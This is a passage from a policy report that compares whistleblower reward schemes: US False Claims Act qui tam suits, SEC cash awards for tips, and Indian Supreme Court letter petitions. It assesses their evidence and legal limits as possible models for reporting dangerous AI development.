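Including cases without a relator, the 2025 total was more than $6.8 billion, also a record. The government may never collect much of that money. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about $2.8 billion of it to three verdicts that are under appeal. *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026), from the Anti-Fraud Coalition, a group that supports whistleblowers, gives the same warning and names the Janssen verdict as an example.

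The payments to relators also suggest that much of the 2025 total had not been collected, since the government pays relators out of what it has collected. The law entitles relators in declined suits to at least a quarter of what comes in, but in 2025 they received $44 million, about 2 percent of the $2.29 billion in settlements and judgments. In 2022 they received $351 million, or 29 percent.

The doubling of suits since 2021 came mostly from outside health care and defense. Suits mainly concerning the Department of Health and Human Services rose only from 389 to 458, and those concerning the Department of Defense from 27 to 41, while those concerning all other agencies rose from 182 to 798. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions pandemic relief programs and unpaid customs duties among the department's targets, which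 may explain part of the increase. Health care still produced about 84 percent of the money from qui tam suits in 2025, but suits take years to bring in money, so it is too early to tell whether the new ones are weaker.

### What it means when the government declines

By common estimates, the Justice Department joins fewer than a quarter of qui tam suits. Critics of the Act sometimes treat the rest as worthless. If the Department had joined exactly a quarter of all suits since 1986, the average suit it joined would have brought in about twenty times as much as the average suit it declined.

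That gap has several possible causes. The Department has limited staff and may decline a sound case because the sum is small, the legal question is awkward, or the relator's lawyers can manage without help. It also tends to join large cases, which would bring in more money whoever ran them. Its involvement may also improve a case, because a company facing the Justice Department has more reason to settle. A low recovery in a declined suit therefore doesn't show that the claim was baseless.

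Some suits that the government declined to join have recovered a great deal. In 2022 these declined suits brought in more than the joined ones, and the large payments to relators show that much of the money was collected. The Janssen case was also a declined suit, according to National Law Review's *The Third Circuit Joins the FCA Constitutionality Debate* (2026), but it is a less comfortable example for the Act's defenders. Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*, a page that tracks qui tam litigation, reports that the Justice Department told the appeals court in August 2025 that the trial judge had made multiple errors. The government thought the courts should reconsider a case in which a private party had won it $1.64 billion. Without that verdict, declined suits would have brought in about $650 million in 2025.

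The Department's decision whether to join still discourages weak suits, because the relator's larger share seldom makes up for losing the Department's help. Suppose the government lost $10 million, so that a win is worth $30 million. If the Department joins and the relator has a 90 percent chance of winning a 20 percent share, she can expect $5.4 million on average. If it declines and her chance falls to 20 percent, a 30 percent share is worth $1.8 million on average, and her lawyers have to pay for the litigation. Many relators would then drop the case, including some whose allegations were true.

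David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, assembled data on some 4,000 qui tam suits to study the lawyers who bring them and the Justice Department's role. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012) reports that law firms with experience of these suits generally got better results than newcomers. That counts against the idea that experienced firms make their money by filing many weak cases, since firms that did so should get worse results. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013) examines the Department as a gatekeeper, which can help good cases, end bad ones and leave the rest to private lawyers.

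Experienced lawyers also screen claims. A lawyer who is paid only out of a recovery has good reason to turn away a client with weak evidence. She has the same reason to turn away a client with strong evidence of a serious danger if it cost the government only $50,000, because the recovery would be small.

### Evidence on detection

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds that came to light at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. To test whether money encourages whistleblowing, they compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often bring qui tam suits, with other industries. Employees detected 41 percent of the fraud cases in health care and 14 percent elsewhere, according to *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019). The difference is significant at the 1 percent level despite a small sample.

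This is good evidence that rewards bring insiders forward, but not proof, because health care may differ from other industries in other ways. Its frauds often involve bills and patient records that many employees see, whereas a handful of executives can falsify a company's accounts. But the comparison may also understate the effect of rewards, because employees in some other industries, such as defense, can bring qui tam suits too.

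A better test would vary the reward but not the industry. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, came closer by using appeals court rulings that increased relators' financial incentives under the False Claims Act. After such rulings, relators filed more suits, and the Justice Department investigated for longer. The share of suits the Department joined rose, as did the share that ended in settlement. If higher rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, both shares should have fallen.

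However, these results come from raising rewards for people who could already earn a great deal, in a system where both the Department and private lawyers screened the claims. They don't show that a new agency with ten employees could offer the same rewards and get equally good reports.

### Evidence on deterrence

Government statistics don't include fraud that companies never commit because they fear a qui tam suit. Leder-Luis (2020), whose work Nyreröd and Spagnolo describe, tried to measure this deterrence using Medicare claims from 1999 to 2016. He examined spending on the types of care at issue in four large whistleblower cases that ended in settlements. To estimate what spending would have been without each case, he used the synthetic control method, which compares the disputed care with a weighted average of similar types of care. If spending on the disputed care falls after the lawsuit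 while the average doesn't, the difference is the estimated effect.

Leder-Luis found that the four cases deterred more than $18 billion of spending in their first five years. On average, the deterred spending was 6.7 times the settlement. Nyreröd and Spagnolo call this a lower bound because it leaves out companies that gave up unrelated frauds for fear of being sued next. That is reasonable for the four cases, but they were unusually large, and the average qui tam suit could well have deterred much less. The method also counts as deterrence any drop in spending on the treatment that something else caused around the same time, such as a change in Medicare's payment rules. Some of the decline might also have come from doctors avoiding legitimate treatments near the legal line, so it matters that Leder-Luis also examined patients' health.

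Many states have their own false claims laws. A company can become exposed to such a law when the state's pension fund buys its shares, because fraud that lowers the company's value then costs the state money. Berger and Lee (2019), summarized by Spagnolo and Nyreröd, estimate that this exposure reduced the probability of fraud by 5 to 9 percent. Auditors also charged exposed companies 4.5 to 6 percent less, which suggests that they saw a lower risk.

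The program's returns seem large compared with its costs. Spagnolo and Nyreröd cite an estimate by Carson and colleagues that recoveries under the Act between 1997 and 2001 produced $14 to $52 of benefits for each dollar of costs. They note that a full accounting would also include costs to companies and whistleblowers.

### The constitutional challenge in *Zafirov*

The Act's opponents argue that the Constitution doesn't let private people enforce the government's claims. They won for the first time in a case that Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, brought in 2019. She accused her employer and related companies of giving Medicare false diagnosis codes to increase Medicare's payments, and the government declined to join. In September 2024 Judge Kathryn Mizelle dismissed the case under the Appointments Clause, which governs how "Officers of the United States" are appointed. She reasoned that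 informants who sue under the Act exercise significant government authority and hold a continuing office without having been appointed to it.

On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, unanimously overturned her ruling. Akerman's *Control Was the Question, Continuity Was the Answer* (2026) explains that the court found that relators don't hold a continuing office, because their role lasts for one case. They receive no salary, only a single payment if they succeed. A successor can't take over the role as a new official would, and if a relator dies, the claim passes to the relator's estate. The court therefore didn't need to consider how much authority relators have.

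The appeals court sent two other arguments back to the trial court, where they remain undecided. The defendants argue that a relator in a declined case uses executive power without enough supervision. They cite the Vesting Clause, which gives executive power to the president, and the Take Care Clause, which makes the president responsible for the faithful execution of the laws. Zafirov has argued that her suit adds to the president's power by giving the government a third option besides spending its own resources or doing nothing. The government's power to dismiss qui tam suits makes them unreliable against an unwilling administration, but it also supports the case that they are constitutional.

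Other courts could reach the question first. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) describes pending challenges in the Third Circuit, which has referred the Janssen case to a mediator, and in the Fifth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit case concerns a $16.5 million Medicare fraud judgment, according to Bloomberg Law's *False Claims Act Backed by Judges Since ‘Outlier’ Decision* (2026). Morgan Lewis also reports that three Supreme Court justices have raised doubts about the Act. But on May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal in which the drug company Eli Lilly asked whether qui tam is unconstitutional, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Streck v. Eli Lilly & Co* (2026) records.

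The best defense of the Act is probably the long history of qui tam suits. Diego Zambrano, a Stanford law professor who filed a brief supporting the relator in the Fifth Circuit, told Bloomberg Law that they "were legion before, during, and after the founding". The government also relies on this history. Akerman quotes its concession in *Zafirov* that if qui tam "were a recent development", it would raise "substantial questions" under the two remaining clauses.

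That concession should worry anyone drafting a new federal qui tam law for AI. Supporters could reply that qui tam suits have a long history, but a suit over a missing safety test would be further from the historical examples than a suit over a false bill. A state law would avoid this objection because the clauses at issue concern the federal executive. California's Proposition 65, for example, already lets private enforcers keep part of a penalty.

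### Why the model needs public money that was lost

The False Claims Act works well partly because losses from fraud can be measured in money. If a company overcharged the government by $5 million, a court can use that sum to set damages and the informant's reward, and a lawyer can use it to judge whether the case is worth taking. If the government lost nothing, there are no damages to triple. The Act still allows a penalty for each false claim, but only if someone claimed government money or avoided paying money owed to the government.

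A developer can build a dangerous AI system without making a false claim for government money. Suppose it trains a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, skips the tests that would have shown this, and uses the model only inside the company. The government has paid nothing for the model, so an engineer who knows about the skipped tests has no false claim to sue over, however serious the danger.

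The Act could apply if the developer sold the model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the tests. The Justice Department already pursues contractors who knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements, and a contract could similarly require safety tests. The relator would have to show that the developer knew the certification was false, which excludes honest mistakes. She would also have to show that the lie was material, meaning roughly that it could have influenced the decision to pay. If the agency knew about the missing tests and kept paying, her case would be much weaker.

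Jackson's vaccine case shows how indirect an argument under the Act can become. She was concerned about how a clinical trial was conducted. To bring that concern under the Act, she alleged that manipulated data had led the FDA to authorize the vaccine, and that the government had therefore paid false claims when it bought doses. The government dropped the case before any court tested that theory at trial. An AI engineer could face the same difficulty, with more of the evidence held inside the company.

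Even when the Act applies, the reward depends on the size of the government's payment, not the danger. If a developer lied about its biological weapons tests in a $2 million contract, then, leaving penalties aside, damages could be at most $6 million and the relator's share at most $1.8 million. A hospital employee who exposed $100 million in false bills could receive up to $90 million. Congress could instead set a fixed penalty for lying about a safety test and pay informants a share of it, whether or not the government had bought anything. But it is less clear that a relator could sue over such a lie in federal court, because *Stevens* based the relator's standing on the assignment of a claim for damages.

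## Cash awards for tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission

An informant who only sends a tip isn't suing anyone, so the rules on standing don't affect her. The SEC runs the best-known program that pays for tips. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

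### From a tip to an award

Anyone can send a tip through the SEC's website, but the agency alone decides whether to act on it. If the agency ignores the tip, the informant gets no award, whereas a relator can continue her suit without the Justice Department.

If the SEC does act and wins sanctions of more than $1 million, it must pay between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects to the people whose original information led to the result. Informants in smaller cases get nothing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had identified key witnesses and helped staff prepare subpoenas, but paid nothing at the time because it had not collected any money. Awards come from a fund of money paid by violators.

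The percentage is fairly predictable in smaller cases. Since December 2020 the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million, which means the agency collected no more than about $16.7 million. The presumption applies only if she did not take part in the wrongdoing, delay unreasonably or obstruct her employer's compliance system. In fiscal 2024 the SEC applied it in about 90 percent of the cases small enough to qualify.

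Informants can wait a long time for the money. They can't apply until the enforcement case has ended and the SEC has posted a notice about it. They then have 90 days to apply. Lawyers in the agency's Office of the Whistleblower ask investigators for formal statements about what each applicant contributed, and the lawyers recommend an award or a denial to a staff committee. The committee makes a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest. Any commissioner then has 30 days to request a review by the full Commission, and an applicant who loses can appeal to a federal court.

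Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 annual report gives an average processing time. In fiscal 2024 the office received 396 applications and the Commission issued 163 final orders, though one order can cover several people. Payment can also lag behind the decision. The SEC paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025 but granted only $60 million in new awards that year, so most of the money must have been for earlier awards.

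The program covers only violations of securities law. An engineer who reported a dangerous AI model could earn an award only if the developer had also, for example, misled its investors.

### Anonymity, retaliation and contracts that silence people

Unlike a relator, an SEC informant can stay anonymous, even to the agency, if she hires a lawyer to submit the tip for her. She has to identify herself to the SEC before it pays her, but not to the public. With some exceptions, the law forbids SEC staff to disclose anything that could reasonably reveal who an informant is. When the SEC publishes an award order, it usually removes the name of the case and the award percentage.

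These rules protect whistleblowers less inside the company. Spagnolo and Nyreröd point out that an employer can typically guess who reported it, because few people had the information and most whistleblowers complain internally first.

Dodd-Frank lets an employee who suffers retaliation sue for reinstatement and double her lost pay. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this right to people who had reported to the SEC, so an employee who goes only to her manager can't use it. The SEC can bring a retaliation case itself, but by September 2024 it had done so only five times.

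The agency has more often enforced its rule against impeding people from contacting it. It had brought 32 such cases by the same date, 11 of them in fiscal 2024. In the largest, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that let hundreds of clients answer the SEC's questions but not approach the agency on their own. GQG Partners paid $500,000, partly because it had made 12 job candidates sign agreements that stopped them from volunteering information to the government. Seven other companies together paid more than $3 million over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up their right to an award.

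The numbers may differ because retaliation is harder to prove. The SEC has to establish why an employer fired somebody, whereas a contract that forbids reporting is itself the evidence.

### How two people produced a record number of tips

The SEC reported record numbers of tips in fiscal 2023 and again in 2024. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) questions whether the 2024 record means much, because the SEC disclosed that two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's 24,980 tips (56 percent). The same two people sent nearly 7,000 the year before.

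| Fiscal year | Tips | From two people | From everyone else | People given awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12,322 | not given | at most 12,322 | | |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 | | about $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

Tips from everyone else fell slightly in 2024, the record year, then rose by more than a third in 2025. The total largely hides this increase because the two people sent fewer tips that year. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) says the mass filings raise important questions about the SEC's controls.

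The amount of money awarded varies even more than the number of tips. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026) reports that awards fell from $600 million in 2023 to $60 million in 2025. Very large awards explain some of this variation. A single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024, well over a third of that year's total.

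The SEC gave 65 whistleblower awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency had rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of that year. Later in the year, when awards stood at $88 million, Whistleblower Network News calculated that nearly 90 percent of the money had gone to three people, so an employee deciding whether to risk her career would be unwise to count on the average award.

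Future awards depend on how many cases the SEC brings and wins. Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions* puts the number of actions in fiscal 2026 at 22 percent below the previous year. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but it treats $235 million of that as already satisfied in a case another party brought. If it collected the rest, and informants had helped in every case, awards at the maximum 30 percent would total about $258 million. The actual figure will probably be far lower, since many cases start without an informant. An administration that lost interest in enforcement could shrink the program by bringing fewer cases, without changing any whistleblower rule.

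### Whether paid tips uncover fraud

The program appears to uncover wrongdoing that the SEC had not found. According to the agency's records, 27 of the 47 people who received awards in fiscal 2024 had prompted it to open an investigation or examination that led to an enforcement case. The other 20 contributed significantly to investigations that were already open. The SEC might have discovered some of this wrongdoing later by other means, but starting earlier can limit investors' losses when a fraud is still under way. In fiscal 2025, one informant alerted staff to a suspected ongoing fraud and received about $2 million after the SEC helped to stop it.

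Informants don't need inside access to win an award. In fiscal 2024, about 38 percent of winners were outsiders, who can include investors, competitors and people who follow the market. Outsiders can qualify by analyzing public information if the analysis reveals something not generally known. Ten of the 47 awards were based at least partly on such analysis, and the other 37 were based on knowledge the informant hadn't taken from public sources.

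Call and colleagues (2018), whose work Spagnolo and Nyreröd summarize, examined US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Cases that involved a whistleblower started sooner and ended in higher penalties and more prison time for executives. The study shows only a correlation. Informants may have supplied valuable evidence, but employees may also have been more likely to report the worst frauds.

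Filler and Markham (2018) are less impressed, calculating that cases linked to whistleblowers produced only about 5 percent of the SEC's recoveries between 2012 and 2016. Spagnolo and Nyreröd reply that the whistleblower office had around 30 of the SEC's 4,301 employees, less than 1 percent of the staff.

They also roughly compare costs and benefits. By 2018 the SEC had received about 28,100 tips and won $1.7 billion in sanctions from successful ones, or about $60,500 per tip received. Thirty employees on the agency's highest salary would have cost about $2,260 per tip. Even if the SEC would have recovered 90 percent of the money without informants, the remaining $6,050 per tip would still exceed that cost.

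This calculation leaves out the cost of much of the work. The whistleblower office mostly handles award claims. Lawyers, accountants and market specialists in a separate Office of Market Intelligence screen the tips, and investigators then spend months or years on the cases that remain. If those employees cost more than about $3,800 per tip, the program would lose money under the 90 percent assumption. But that assumption is deliberately harsh, and the calculation doesn't count frauds that companies never committed because they feared being reported.

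### Evidence on deterrence of accounting fraud

A company that wants to look more profitable can record sales before customers have paid or postpone recording its costs. Accountants call the gap between reported profit and cash received "accruals", and abnormally high or low accruals can be a sign of manipulation. Wiedman and Zhu (2018), whom Spagnolo and Nyreröd also cite, found that abnormal accruals at US companies fell by about 11 percent after Dodd-Frank. This is weak evidence about awards, because the Act also changed many other financial rules and the economy was then recovering from a crisis.

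Philip Berger and Heemin Lee used a better comparison in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). Before 2010, state false claims laws already let employees at companies partly owned by certain state pension funds earn rewards for reporting fraud, so the SEC program should have changed less for those companies than for the rest. Berger and Lee found that, after the Act, accounting fraud fell by more at the companies where rewards were new.

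The method removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the economic recovery. It assumes that fraud would have followed the same path in both groups without the program. Pension funds choose their investments, so the companies they own may differ from others in ways that affect fraud. This is still much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, and it concerns the program itself.

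Reports can also change a company's behavior without any reward. Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for reporting fraud between 2003 and 2010. Before the complaints, these companies had misreported their finances more often than similar companies, which suggests that many of the employees were right. Accounting irregularities became less common for at least two years after the complaints. Rewards may therefore help mainly by persuading more people to report, rather than by making each report more effective.

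### Why so few people are barred from the program

The SEC can permanently exclude anyone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It excluded one person in fiscal 2024 and five in fiscal 2025. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *False Narratives Around False Whistleblower Reporting* counts five exclusions up to February 2024, including that of a person who had filed more than 1,600 applications. The firm, which represents whistleblowers, compares these five with more than 42,000 tips since fiscal 2021 and concludes that fears of frivolous reports are unfounded.

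The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the exclusions concern award claims rather than tips. People apply for awards after the SEC has won a case, so the rule mostly affects people who claim money for cases they had nothing to do with. Someone could send thousands of worthless tips without breaking the rule, as long as they never applied for an award.

The SEC received about 52,000 tips in fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined and gave awards to 95 people. Excluding the tips that came from two people each year, that is roughly one award for every 270 tips. The ratio is approximate because awards are usually for tips made several years earlier.

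Most of the unsuccessful tips may not have been frivolous. They may include honest mistakes, reports of something the SEC already knew or another agency should handle, and correct tips that led to a penalty of less than $1 million. The annual reports don't separate these groups, so outsiders can't calculate how many tips were frivolous.

Law firms that represent whistleblowers publish many of the figures in this debate, and they profit when more people report, so their numbers need checking. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto found that courts made the whistleblower pay the defendant's legal fees for a frivolous or harassing claim in 43 of 15,964 False Claims Act suits. The firm gives this as 0.0027 percent, but the correct figure is 0.27 percent. That is still low, though it leaves out baseless suits that whistleblowers dropped before a judge ruled on them.

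The SEC has to screen award claims as well as tips. In fiscal 2025 it denied awards to 275 people, nearly six times as many as it paid. It uses a shorter procedure for claims that are easy to reject, and started 198 denials that way during the year. The SEC says frivolous claims slow its review of good ones, so people who reported real fraud wait longer for their awards.

### Lawyers who know the agency

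Many informants hire lawyers who work for a share of the award. As in qui tam suits, these lawyers turn away weak cases, which gives them a large influence on who gets heard. In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, found that clients did disproportionately well when their lawyers appeared repeatedly before the agency. Some of these lawyers used to work there.

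Officials can move from the SEC's whistleblower office to firms that represent whistleblowers. Sean McKessy, the office's first head, is now a partner at one, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026).

Platt's finding doesn't prove favoritism, because former officials' clients could win more awards even if staff treated every tip alike. Former officials know what investigators need, and informants with the best evidence can choose the best-known lawyers. But staff sorting thousands of tips may also start with tips from people they know and trust. That could be a sensible way to find good tips and still be unfair to an engineer or accountant who can't get a well-known lawyer to represent her.

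Secrecy makes the two explanations hard to tell apart. The SEC hides details in its award orders to protect informants, so the public cannot check whether similar tips were treated alike. An independent auditor with access to the confidential files could check this without exposing anyone.

Rival companies could also capture the agency, since a competitor can be an eligible informant. Companies with money for research and lawyers could end up choosing many of the agency's targets.

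### The British regulators' case against rewards

In 2013 a British parliamentary commission on banking standards called for research into the effect of whistleblower rewards in the United States. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise British finance, responded in 2014 with a note strongly opposing such rewards. According to *The Inside Track* (Lockhart 2024), the regulators doubted that rewards would attract good tips or that the benefits would justify the cost. They feared that people in the market would entrap one another and that employees would bypass internal reporting systems. They also objected that only a few whistleblowers would be paid.

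Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, respond that many official claims in this debate have no evidence behind them or contradict independent research. They are particularly persuasive about cost. In their 2019 survey, they found no serious cost-benefit analysis supporting the regulators' worry. Given their own estimate, though it is incomplete, the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the SEC program wastes money.

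The evidence on the quality of tips is more mixed. The regulators predicted more approaches from "opportunist" and uninformed people, and the SEC's mass filers fit that description reasonably well if their tips are as poor as they appear from the numbers. The SEC has still kept finding cases worth pursuing among the other tips.

SEC rules address several of the other worries. An informant can receive a larger percentage if she reports internally first. In 2024 the SEC awarded more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal complaints had led the employer to investigate and report itself. The SEC can reduce an award if the informant took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it did so four times for participation and eight times for delay. The rule on delay matters because a fraud that grows usually leads to a larger penalty, and therefore a larger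 award. The SEC can reduce awards only for misconduct it discovers, so these counts don't measure how often informants encouraged colleagues to break the law and then reported them.

Few informants are paid, as the regulators pointed out, but a program can deter wrongdoing without paying many people. Amir and colleagues (2018), whom Spagnolo and Nyreröd summarize, studied a hotline that Israel's tax authority opened in 2013, offering rewards for tips. The authority processed about 250 reports that year and paid two rewards, yet tax collections rose significantly in industries with a high risk of tax avoidance. A large publicity campaign ran at the same time, so the rewards may have contributed little.

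Britain has since moved some way toward the American approach. Its competition authority has offered rewards for information about cartels since 2008, at first up to £100,000. Spagnolo and Nyreröd thought sums of that size too small to bring many people forward, given what whistleblowers can lose, and criticized the authority for publishing no data on the results. The authority raised the limit to £250,000 in 2023. The tax authority went further in November 2025, offering informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax collected if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. This scheme is close to the SEC's model but applies to tax, not to the banks and markets that the 2014 note was about.

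## Letters treated as petitions by the Supreme Court of India

In India a person can sometimes start a case in the Supreme Court by mailing it a letter. Article 32 of the Constitution lets people go straight to the Court to enforce fundamental rights, such as the rights to life and to freedom from forced labor. They normally file a writ petition, a formal application for a court order, with a supporting sworn statement. Since 1979 the Court has also treated some letters as writ petitions, even when the writer complains about harm to someone else. Indian lawyers call these cases public interest litigation (PIL), a term that also covers formal petitions brought for the public's benefit.

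### How the Court came to accept letters

The first public interest litigation (PIL) case that the Court admitted was *Hussainara Khatoon*, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *On an Average, the Court Receives over 25,000 PILs a Year*. The Legal Lock's *Hussainara Khatoon & Ors vs Home Secretary, State Of Bihar* traces the case to an Indian Express article about people awaiting trial in the jails of Bihar, a state in eastern India. Some had already spent longer in jail than the maximum sentence for their alleged crimes. A lawyer, Pushpa Kapila Hingorani, took up their case. In *Hussainara Khatoon & Ors. vs. Home Secretary, State of Bihar, Patna* (1979), the Court recognized a right to a speedy trial and held that free legal help for the poor is essential to a fair procedure.

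That case also showed the risk of acting quickly on an outsider's information. In April 1979 the Court ordered the release of two men three days after Hingorani submitted a list with their names on it. In May the state's lawyer replied that neither man had been held beyond his maximum sentence (*Hussainara Khatoon And Others (vi) v. Home Secretary, State Of Bihar*, 1979).

The first famous letter came the same year from Sunil Batra, a prisoner on death row in Delhi's Tihar jail. He wrote to a Supreme Court judge that a head warder had brutally assaulted another prisoner. The warder wanted money from the victim's relatives, according to the University of Minnesota's *Legislation concerning prisons*. The Court turned the letter into a habeas corpus case, which normally tests whether a detention is lawful. Krishna Iyer (1979) wrote in *Sunil Batra (ii) v. Delhi Administration* that "forms were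 forsaken since freedom was at stake." Batra had to supply only the allegation, because the Court also appointed an amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the judges and represents neither side. According to the headnote to *Sunil Batra Vs. Delhi Administration* (1979), the amicus could visit the prison, meet the prisoner, read documents and interview witnesses.

*S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981) turned these exceptions into a general rule, although the case had nothing to do with poverty. It concerned a government circular on the appointment of High Court judges, which the petitioners saw as a threat to judicial independence (Asian Development Bank, *SP Gupta vs. Union of India, AIR 1982 SC 149*). The Court held that if people can't come to court because of poverty, disability or social disadvantage, any member of the public acting in good faith can do so on their behalf. It added that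 it would "readily respond to even a letter" (elaw.in).

This still left room to argue that a letter was not a proper petition, and that the Court should not collect evidence for the person who wrote it. The Court answered both arguments in a case about stone quarries.

### The quarries of Faridabad

Bandhua Mukti Morcha (the Bonded Labor Liberation Front) campaigns for people who must work to pay off a debt. The creditor typically makes sure the debt never ends, and the worker's children may inherit it. Early in 1982 the group surveyed quarries in Faridabad, a district of Haryana state close to Delhi. On February 25 it wrote to Justice P. N. Bhagwati of the Supreme Court. The letter identified 55 bonded laborers, most by name, and came with statements the workers had signed or marked with a thumbprint. It also described accidents, tuberculosis from stone dust, and middlemen who took about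 a third of the workers' pay.

In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha vs Union Of India & Others*, Bhagwati (1983) relates that the judges treated the letter as a petition the next day and sent two lawyers to the quarries as commissioners, or court-appointed fact-finders. The lawyers went that weekend and reported on March 2. The air was so full of dust that they found it hard to breathe. Workers drank dirty water from a stream and lived in huts too low to stand up in. When it rained during the interviews, the lawyers took shelter in one of the huts and got drenched. At one site 22 people said they were bonded laborers, and at another a hundred said that the contractor kept them there by force.

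The Court gave the report to the quarry operators so that they could dispute it. It also asked S. B. Patwardhan, of the Indian Institute of Technology, to study all the quarries in the district and suggest improvements. His study took less than four months. Haryana had to pay his expenses of 2,078 rupees and a fee of 1,000 rupees that the judges added.

Haryana and the operators objected that a letter was not a petition, that the Court had no power to appoint commissioners, and that the reports were worthless because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses. Haryana also argued that the workers might be forced laborers but were not "bonded" as the statute defined it, so the state had no duty to help them start new lives.

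The Court rejected all of these arguments in December 1983. Bhagwati pointed out that Article 32 guarantees a right to use "appropriate proceedings" without specifying who may use it or what form the proceedings must take. He reasoned that a letter can be appropriate because someone writing on behalf of people who can't come to court shouldn't have to pay for a lawyer. He defended the commissioners on similar grounds. In an ordinary lawsuit each side finds its own evidence, so a quarry worker who can't leave the quarry will always lose. A commissioner's report therefore counts as prima facie evidence, enough to establish a fact unless the other side answers it with sworn statements. The judges decide how much weight the report deserves. The Court also said it would presume that anyone doing forced labor was working off a debt, and so was "bonded", unless the employer or the state proved otherwise.

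Bhagwati accepted that the Court might not be able to make a government pass new laws to give workers decent conditions. He relied instead on India's existing labor statutes, which Haryana and the central government had failed to enforce. Someone who wrote to the Court about a dangerous but legal AI system would have a weaker case, because the government would not have failed to enforce any statute.

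Justice R. S. Pathak agreed with the result but was uneasy about the method. He warned that an unverified letter might be used to coerce or blackmail the person it accused, and he wanted the Court to insist on some verification before it summoned anyone. The Morcha had written to Justice Bhagwati, who was known to be sympathetic. Pathak objected to letters addressed to a particular judge, since the Court as a whole decides who hears a case.

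### What changed at the quarries

The judgment contained 21 directions. The Court gave Haryana six weeks to set up local committees to look for bonded labor, and required that workers receive the minimum wage within the same period. Other directions covered drinking water, latrines, dust, medical care and training in the use of explosives. The Court kept the case open and appointed a senior Labor Ministry official to check on progress.

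In April 1984 a minister told Parliament that Haryana had reported no bonded labor (Parliament of India, 1984). According to *Bandhua Mukti Morcha vs Union Of India And Ors* (Misra, 1991), however, the Labor Ministry official identified bonded laborers and found that nothing very substantial had been done to carry out the directions. The state had released and resettled 26 percent of those identified, nearly 30 percent did not want to go home, and 41 percent had left the quarries. In 1989 another investigator found that most of the people released had come back to the mines and that the number of bonded laborers had grown. Haryana had set up the committees, and they had held many meetings, but the investigator found nothing useful in the Faridabad committee's records.

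By then the Morcha and the Labor Ministry disagreed about how many people needed help. The Morcha listed 3,993 people, and the ministry counted 523. The Court sent out a committee with members from both sides, which went from site to site and identified 1,983. Some of the people on the Morcha's list had probably moved away.

The Court closed the case in August 1991, nine and a half years after the letter. It complained that Haryana had not taken its intervention "in the proper spirit". It also conceded that, as a supreme court with a crowded docket, it was badly placed to supervise quarries. It left the roughly 2,000 identified workers in Haryana's care.

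Officials in the Ranga Reddy district of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, did much better. According to Bhagwati's judgment, they released over 3,000 quarry workers within six months after the Court took up two similar petitions. The difference seems to have been mostly how willing local officials were to act. A letter petition can force an unwilling government to face an investigation, but the same government usually has to carry out the remedy.

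### How the Court screens letters

Letters kept coming, and in December 1988 the full Court adopted rules for sorting them. The Supreme Court of India's *Compilation of Guidelines to Be Followed for Entertaining Letters/Petitions* contains these rules with later changes. A letter goes first to a PIL Cell in the registry, the Court's administrative office. Staff check whether it falls into one of ten permitted categories:

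- bonded labor
- neglected children
- unpaid minimum wages and other breaches of labor law, except in individual cases
- complaints from prisoners
- complaints against the police, including deaths in custody
- violence against women
- harassment of people from disadvantaged castes, tribes and classes
- pollution, drugs, food adulteration, heritage, wildlife and "other matters of public importance"
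- complaints from riot victims
- family pensions

The Court won't treat a letter as public interest litigation (PIL) if it concerns a dispute with a landlord, a government job, admission to a college, or a request to speed up a case in a lower court.

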